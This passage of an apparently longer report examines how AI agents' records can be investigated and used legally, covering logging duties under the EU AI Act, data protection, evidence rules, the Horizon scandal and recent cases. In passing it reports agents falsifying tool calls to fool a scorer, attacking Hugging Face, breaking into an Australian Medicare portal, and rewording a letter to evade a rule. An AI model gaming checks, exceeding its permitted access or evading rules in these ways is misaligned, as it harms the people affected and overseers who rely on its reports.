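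The agents' reasoning seems to have been fairly candid. Many wanted to falsify their tool calls to fool the scorer, but a search of all the transcripts found no sign that they tried to disguise their chains of thought. The investigators suggest that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought may explain this. They also found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. But GPT-5.6 Sol did the searching, and it tended to view the agents charitably, so it could have missed subtle examples.

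### Whether a model's internal activations can check its words

While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described the technique in 2016. In principle, a probe could detect that a model was representing "this wording avoids the filter" even though the model had written something else in its reasoning.

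It is hard to know what a probe has found. To train one for the rent case, researchers would need many correctly labelled examples of the model complying with a rule and of it evading one. They could create these by instructing the model to do one or the other, but the probe might then learn to detect the instruction instead of the intent. Even an accurate probe would show only that the model represented an idea, not that the idea affected the letter. To test that, investigators would have to alter the activations and see whether the letter changed.

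Ordinary logs don't contain activations, so an investigator would have to recompute them by running the same model on the original text. A deployer using a provider's model generally can't do this. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives to reading the chain of thought that it is still investigating. For now, investigators could use activations to choose which explanation to test, but activations are a poor basis for telling a court what an agent intended.

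### Which inferences the written reasoning supports

The table ranks inferences from the best supported to the least, assuming that the investigator has the full chain of thought.

| Inference | Rent case | Hugging Face attack | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent took account of a fact it wrote down | It counted the payment as a charge | It recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task | Later actions or the original input can confirm it |
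| The written plan guided the action | Doubtful, since the task was short | Likely, since the work took days | Long tasks usually need written steps |
| The stated aim was one of its aims | It wanted to send an arrears letter | It wanted to learn about the scorer | Conduct can support it, but other aims may be missing |
| The stated aim was its main aim | It reworded the letter to comply | It cared more about the scorer than about solutions | Several aims can produce the same words and actions |
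| A factor it didn't mention played no part | It wasn't trying to get past the rule | It had no wish to hide from people | Models often omit things that influenced them |

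## Legal duties to keep records, and the rights of the people in them

An investigator can assess an agent's reasoning only if someone has kept the text. If the housing association deleted the transcript a week after sending the letter, the tenant would want to know whether the law had required the association to keep it. The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules on keeping such records. The association charges rent in pounds, so it is presumably British and the Act wouldn't apply to it, but suppose for now that it were in Ireland.

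### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 12* requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or change substantially, help its provider monitor it once it is on the market, and help its deployer monitor its operation, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. None of these purposes is to help a person dispute what the system did to them.

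The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, for which Article 12 lists the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A provider of any other high-risk system could arguably comply without a field for approvals or blocked actions. Nian and colleagues proved that without such a field, no amount of other logging would show whether the agent had followed a rule about approvals.

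Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't settle whether a transcript counts as a log of events. If it does, the six-month minimum would rule out the shorter periods that AWS suggests for operational logs.

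The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the rent case, the provider is probably the software company that sold the agent to the association, not the company that trained the model. The company that trained the model may have the only copy of the full chain of thought, and neither article clearly requires it to keep that copy.

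Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

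This right doesn't entitle the tenant to see the log. The association could truthfully reply that an agent drafted the letter because of an apparent debt and that a clerk approved it, without revealing the misread credit. The tenant would do better to ask how the association arrived at £1,240.

### When the duties start, and which agents they miss

The logging duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

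The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not have been delayed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands, people may already have this right against deployers that do not yet have to keep the logs an explanation would draw on. A deployer might argue that the right does not apply yet, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules, which are also in Chapter III, take effect.

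Many agents that act on people will still be outside the high-risk class after those dates. The table applies the Act's list of high-risk uses to agents from earlier sections, as if they all operated in the EU.

| Agent | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Luna, which recommended a dismissal | Yes. The list includes decisions to end employment |
| The rent-arrears agent | Probably not. The list includes decisions to grant or withdraw essential public assistance, but not ordinary debt collection |
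| The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh | No. The list doesn't include writing code or blog posts |
| OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal | No. The list doesn't include looking up statistics, and the Act largely exempts testing before release |

An agent with a listed use can also fall outside the class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. An employer might argue that an agent does only preparatory work when it drafts warnings for a manager to approve. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may limit such arguments.

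Classification depends mainly on what the provider intended the system to do. This works reasonably well for a program that ranks job applicants but badly for general-purpose agents, because much of the harm comes from things nobody intended them to do. For example, the agent that attacked Shambaugh was supposed to fix bugs, according to its deployer.

### Standards for what a log contains

The Act leaves open what a log must contain, so technical standards will have to fill in much of the detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems. In 2025 it reached the stage at which national bodies vote on a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

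The European standards matter more legally. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. These standards missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited this as a main reason for proposing the delay. A deployer that buys an agent in the meantime would be wise to write the log fields it needs into the contract, including what the approver saw.

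### Older rules for brokers, and newer ones in California

US securities brokers have had stricter record-keeping duties for decades. The main rule on preserving records, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to a broker's messages whether a person or an AI agent wrote them.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | SEC Rule 17a-4 |
|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Events relevant to three general purposes | Specified records, including communications about the firm's business |
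| How long | At least six months | Three or six years for most records |
| Protection against alteration | Nothing specific to logs | Storage that nobody can rewrite, or an audit trail of every change and deletion |

The SEC's rule for brokers would have required keeping the tenant's letter for at least three years. It might not have covered the blocked draft, which the agent never sent, or the reasoning behind it. The SEC wrote the rule to preserve firms' communications, and the archives never included a person's reasons for writing a message either.

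In September 2022, the SEC announced that 16 firms would pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties because their staff had discussed business in text messages that the firms didn't keep. A firm whose agent contacts customers through a service outside its archive would have the same gap in its records.

Some US states have rules that apply directly to agents' records. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The requirement could apply to Luna, whose shop is in San Francisco, if Andon Labs is large enough to be covered by the state's employment discrimination law. The company would then probably have to keep the exchange containing its employee's leading question until at least August 2030.

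From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also let people ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, including one about housing. The right applies where the system replaced or substantially replaced human judgement. The regulations define human involvement as a person being able to interpret the output, reviewing it along with other relevant information, and having the authority to change the result. The clerk probably would not meet this definition, having seen neither the account nor the blocked draft.

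### What data protection law adds and takes away

Keeping full logs can conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in a similar form, requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to delete it once they no longer need it. A housing association's agent that searches for overdue rent may read hundreds of accounts, including notes about illness or job loss. If the association keeps every transcript for years, it protects the few tenants who later complain but also stores sensitive details about all the others.

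The same law also lets the tenant ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the account entries and the letter. The association may have to remove details about other people first. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a bank customer who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data, the EU's Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why the bank had consulted it. He could learn the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then their own rights had to be considered. The tenant could therefore find out that someone approved the letter, and when, but not necessarily the clerk's name.

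She can also ask the association not to delete the data. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a legal claim. This helps when the retention period is short, but only if she asks before the data is deleted.

The Court set the most demanding rule on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form that let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

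The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Re-running an agent can produce this kind of explanation. In the invented re-runs of the rent case, a clearer payment entry prevented most of the notices, and the tenant could understand that without knowing anything about language models. The agent's chain of thought alone might not meet the Court's standard, because it may not describe the procedure the agent actually followed.

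The right to this explanation covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The association could argue that the clerk made the decision, or that a letter threatening the loss of a home isn't a decision at all. The first argument is weaker if she just approved what the agent produced. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it heavily. Neither ruling depends on whether an agent is in the EU's high-risk class, so both can apply to agents outside it. British courts may take the 2025 ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

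### Deleting the content but keeping its hash

Suppose the association wants to erase an entry about a tenant without breaking the hash chain that protects the rest of the log. It can do this if the chain links hashes of the entries instead of the entries themselves. For entry $e_i$, the software generates a random number $r_i$ and calculates

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, e_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

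To erase entry 2, the association deletes $e_2$ and $r_2$ but keeps $c_2$. A verifier can still calculate every later link from $c_2$, and a witness's copy of the latest hash still matches.

The random number keeps the deleted text private. Without it, someone who knew that the entry was an amount between £0.00 and £9,999.99 in a fixed format could hash all one million possibilities in seconds and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is far too many to try. The European Data Protection Board warned in its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains that a hash of personal data can still be personal data.

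The method has several weaknesses:

- Other fields may still identify the tenant, such as an account number or the exact time of the letter.
- The mailing company, the model provider and the association's backups may all have copies of the text.
- Once the text and the random number are gone, the hash can't help anyone to prove what the entry contained.
- A member of staff could delete an embarrassing entry and claim to be protecting someone's privacy.

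The association could reduce the last two problems. If it gave the tenant the random number with her letter, she could later prove that her copy matched the log, even after the association erased its own copy. It could also log each deletion with the time, the legal reason and the person responsible. The tenant would still not know what the blocked draft contained, but she would know that an entry had existed and whom to ask about it.

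### When a court overrides a deletion policy

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the output for copies of their articles. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It exempted some business customers, including those whose agreements required OpenAI to retain nothing.

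OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The people in those conversations weren't parties to the lawsuit. Removing names and addresses partly protects them, but a distinctive story can still identify someone. The same could happen to tenants whose accounts appear in an agent's transcripts, and they wouldn't have chosen to use the agent. An organisation can limit this risk only by recording less or by deleting records on schedule before a dispute begins, because deleting relevant records afterwards can be unlawful.

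### The Medicare portal and the failure to give notice

People can't use a right to see a record if they don't know that an agent has acted on them. OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government portal is a clear example. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked a model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password.

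Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent got in early on 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
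| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI still had its records throughout this period, but for the first 54 days nobody there noticed the evidence of an intrusion in them. The company found it only when it reviewed billions of old runs after the Hugging Face attack. Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian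 inquiry*.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours.

The extra time didn't make the notice accurate. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and an official briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI published its account of what had happened, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's summary of it lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but anyone who relied on the email would have had no reason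 to replace the credentials. Services Australia was right to check OpenAI's account against its own logs, because the notice came from the party responsible.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. A short warning on 12 August, followed by corrections, would have let the agency take the portal offline weeks earlier.

Existing data breach laws fit such a case badly. The GDPR, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a breach of personal data, but the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. Such laws also put the duty mainly on the data's holder, which in this case didn't know about the breach. California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but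 it defines these mainly as incidents involving deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the main ones, which are that the government should consider mandatory incident reporting within a time limit, protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, and a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation is due in 2027. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks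 Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had promised to investigate why the government's systems missed the intrusion. The government hasn't published the review's findings, so the public still doesn't know why.

Much will depend on when the time limit starts. If OpenAI had been required to give notice within 72 hours of documenting the incident, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August, still 57 days after the access. A limit that starts at discovery gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, unless the law also requires them to search their logs. Such searches can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had by then notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

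## Agent records as evidence in court

The housing association in the rent case might carry out its threat and ask a judge to evict the tenant for owing £1,240, or she might sue over the harm the letter did. In an eviction case the association has to prove the debt, and her bank statement would probably defeat the claim without the agent's log. The log matters much more if she sues, because she then has to prove what the association did wrong. She has to obtain the log, someone may have to show that it is genuine, and the judge has to admit it and decide how much it proves.

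### Obtaining the log

In larger civil claims in England, each side must disclose the relevant documents it controls, including electronic documents and those that damage its own case. Claims for up to £10,000 usually follow a simpler procedure, in which each side normally produces only the documents it intends to rely on. In such a claim, the association could produce the clerk's approval and the sent letter but not the blocked draft stored on its server. To see the draft, the tenant would have to ask the judge for a specific order or use her data protection right to a copy of her data.

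She also has to know what to ask for. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking the British government in March how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged".

Ontario may go further than England. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require disclosure of the AI system, how its developer trained it, and the prompts. The agent's standing instructions would be valuable to the tenant. But the Ontario committee consulted on duties for parties who submit AI-generated evidence, so an association that kept its agent's output out of the case might not have to disclose anything under these rules.

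### Showing that the log is genuine

In those larger English claims, the tenant accepts that a disclosed document is genuine unless she serves a notice requiring the association to prove it. Someone without a lawyer could easily miss this step.

US federal courts have more detailed rules. To authenticate a record, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party says it is. The table applies the main rules to the rent log, as if the case were in the United States. The last rule concerns hearsay, which is a separate ground for excluding a record.

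| Federal Rule of Evidence | What the association would provide | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence describing the logging system and showing that it produces an accurate result | Whether the model's own statements in the log are true |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate that the system generated the record | Whether the system is reliable |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a copy matches the original, usually because their hashes match | Whether anyone changed the original before copying it |
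| 803(6) | A witness or certificate showing that staff made their entries at the time, as a regular practice | Whether the circumstances make those entries untrustworthy |

A hash held by an outside witness would help with the open question about Rule 902(14).

The phrase "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) is hard to apply to an agent. The logging system accurately recorded that the model had put the debt at £1,240, although the tenant owed nothing. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability and relays a warning that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. For agents, a court could avoid most of the confusion by requiring the association to specify what it claims the log accurately records.

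### Hearsay, and the agent's account of its own reasons

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. US courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the opponent can't cross-examine whoever made the statement.

The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so output that a machine produces by itself isn't hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image showing a marker labelled with coordinates. The court concluded that the program had placed and labelled the marker automatically, so no person had asserted anything. If someone had placed and labelled it by hand, the label would have been hearsay.

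Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to these rules, expects courts to reach the same conclusion about AI output (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). He reasons that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

An agent's transcript also contains statements by people, which can be hearsay. In the exchange with Luna, the agent managing the shop, an Andon Labs employee said that offline conversations about the worker's lateness had taken place. The company would need a hearsay exception to offer that message as proof of the conversations. The worker could use the same message against the company without an exception, because an employee's statements about their work count as the employer's own.

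The company would most likely rely on Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's account of a collision as a record made in the regular course of business, because its main use was in litigation. An audit trail also exists partly for disputes, but the software writes it for every run, before anyone knows which run will cause one. That makes it easier to defend as routine than a report the company commissions after a complaint. The company would still have to show that the employee's message was a regular record, not just a remark the system happened to save.

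The agent's explanation of its own conduct is the hardest part of the transcript to classify. If the association offers the agent's sentence about sending "a reminder that explains the possible consequences" to prove that the agent meant to comply with the rule, the sentence isn't hearsay under current rules, because no person wrote it. Yet the association would be using it the same way it might use a clerk's note about her own motives, and the agent's explanation could be just as wrong.

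Even if a court treated the agent as a person under the hearsay rule, it might still admit the sentence. Rule 803(3) admits a person's statement of their current intention, on the theory that people usually know what they intend and have had little time to invent a story. Experiments with planted hints give good reason to doubt that language models usually know what they intend. The exception would therefore admit the sentence for a reason that doesn't apply to it.

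A lawyer could restart the model and question it, but its answers might vary. Furman's report suggests that an opponent could use such inconsistencies to undermine AI evidence. A sensible court would admit the agent's statement as proof of what the model wrote, but would want other evidence, such as re-runs, before accepting it as proof of why the model acted.

English civil courts have mostly avoided the classification problem since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, which stopped them from excluding evidence just because it is hearsay. The tenant's judge could treat the sentence as hearsay or not, and the parties would argue about how much weight to give it.

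### What became of proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert in US federal court to show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The rule may not apply if a party offers software's conclusion directly, or through a witness who only ran the software. Furman's committee published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. It would have applied the same standards to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person.

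The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the draft rule, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Many commenters thought the wording was too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports an objection that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others thought the draft was too narrow because it wouldn't help when a party denies having used AI. The Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested limiting the rule to "computer-generated conclusions".

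In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to publish it for another round of comment. The new version covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, wrote in November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three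 years.

Rule 707 would have made little difference to most of the rent log. An entry recording that a letter went out isn't an expert opinion, and the tenant would offer the £1,240 figure to show that the agent was wrong. The rule would matter much more for AI analysis of long records. For example, a party who offered the AI-generated motive labels from the Hugging Face investigation without an expert would have struggled to meet the draft's requirements.

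The draft's explanatory note also tells judges to review what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company with poor logs could therefore have found it harder to use its own system's conclusions in court. A judge can consider the same points now when weighing the evidence.

The committee is also holding back a draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). It sees no urgent need for the rule because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Under the draft, a party alleging that generative AI had fabricated evidence would first have to produce enough evidence to support the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text. This might cause confusion over transcripts, because a model writes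 much of even a genuine transcript. The rule is a better fit for the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified.

### The Horizon scandal

The Horizon cases in the English courts show the danger of trusting a computer record that the other side can't examine. Horizon was an accounting system, run by Fujitsu, that the Post Office introduced in its branches in 1999 and 2000. When it recorded a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the person running the branch, responsible. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system.

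Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible in English criminal cases unless the party offering it proved that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office complained that good prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. Since the repeal, courts have presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary.

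A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault, but subpostmasters didn't have the access to the system that Fujitsu had. Without such access, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains, the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available.

The burden of proof could also shift to someone because they signed off on a record, as happened in a civil case against Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington. The Post Office sued him for a shortfall of nearly £26,000, and he represented himself. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed his branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong, which he couldn't do. The Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 then bankrupted him. The clerk in the rent case could face a similar burden, because she approved a letter on a screen that didn't show the account.

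More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office together. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in the Horizon system could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. He said that to insist Horizon was robust, as the Post Office did, was like maintaining that the earth is flat.

Several of the findings were about the records themselves:

- Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors and thousands of records of faults under investigation. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log during the lawsuit.
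- Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, some of these could look as though the branch had made them.
- Fujitsu also kept detailed audit data, but the Post Office often investigated shortfalls without consulting it.

For example, in 2012 Horizon automatically reversed a bill payment at a branch in Lepton, West Yorkshire, while recovering from a fault. The data the Post Office used suggested that the subpostmaster had reversed it. Fujitsu's fuller data distinguished automatic reversals from manual ones, but the standard extract didn't make the difference clear. An agent's log that doesn't separate what a person did from what software did in their name could mislead a court in the same way.

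The Post Office also argued that Horizon was accurate for the vast majority of transactions. That was beside the point, because disputed records aren't a random sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rent agent sends 300 arrears letters and 280 of them are correct. If 18 of the 20 tenants with wrong letters complain, and so do 12 of the 280 with correct ones, the share of complaints that are justified is

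$$\frac{18}{18 + 12} = 60\%$$

The agent is right 93% of the time, but a judge who presumed it was right in every disputed case would be wrong in most of them.

### Whether England will drop the presumption

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice, quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, said that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption wouldn't have given further protection. The ministry is right that disclosure was central, since Fujitsu's records could have exposed the faults. But the Post Office had less reason to look at those records because the presumption let it win without producing them.

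In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would replace the presumption. A court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would deal with the old complaint about section 69, because most computer evidence is uncontroversial and would need no proof. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, according to a speech reproduced on Parallel Parliament.

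He pointed out that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, yet both countries' criminal courts still function. He also asked whether the change would extend to civil cases, which would include the tenant's dispute.

The presumption is particularly unsuited to an agent because an agent can work properly and still reach wrong conclusions. On the night the agent misread the credit, no software crashed and every component worked as designed. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, separates the direct output of software from digital recordings of what people did, and treats complex AI as a separate category. A court could reasonably draw a similar distinction within one transcript, presuming that the log's clock was right but requiring the association to prove the £1,240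 figure.

### Cases that have used records of AI systems

Few courts have ruled on disputes about agents as such, but several cases have involved records of how AI or other automated systems dealt with people. In some of these cases, the affected person had a good enough record, although the subpostmasters' experience might suggest that the company always has the better one.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything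 on it, so the tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT contributed to his death. Their complaint quotes his messages and alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of them for self-harm content. OpenAI replied that the quotations needed more context and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims come from the two sides' pleadings and are not court findings. Both sides rely on the same conversations, so they mostly dispute what the messages caused and what OpenAI should have done about the flags.

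Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, had almost no record of how software had assessed him. He had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2024 a federal judge in California treated this timing as support for his allegation that Workday's software, not a person, had rejected him. She allowed his claim of discriminatory effects to proceed but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

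In March 2026, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity led to one of the first significant rulings on an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon complained that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding it likely that the agent had entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month.

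| Case | What the record showed | What remained disputed | Whether intent mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The chatbot's exact words | Whether Moffatt should have checked the policy page | No. The tribunal found negligence |
| *Raine* | The conversations; allegedly, internal warnings too | Context, cause, and whether OpenAI did enough | Not the model's. The parents also accuse OpenAI of deliberate choices |
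| *Mobley* | A rejection within an hour, at night | How the software ranked applicants | Not for the claim about effects |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Access to customers' accounts by an agent | Whether a customer's permission is enough | Perplexity's knowledge mattered, not the agent's |

The plaintiffs in these cases needed to know what the AI system had done and what people at the company had known. None of the cases depended on what the system intended, so an investigator preparing for court should usually look at staff messages and safety alerts before paying to investigate the model's motives. A court might still consider those motives indirectly. If re-runs showed that the rent agent often worked around refusals, that would help prove that the association should have known its approval screen was inadequate.

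### The EU's new product liability rules

If the association were in Ireland, the tenant might also have a claim against the company that made the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

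Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a claimant can't use the directive itself against a private company, because EU directives don't directly impose duties on private parties.

The directive gives claimants two kinds of help with evidence. First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help when a transcript runs to two million tokens.

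Second, the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence it was ordered to produce.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The directive's preamble cites a failure to provide legally required logging as an example of a broken safety rule. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a high-risk agent without automatic logs could therefore be presumed defective. When a case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

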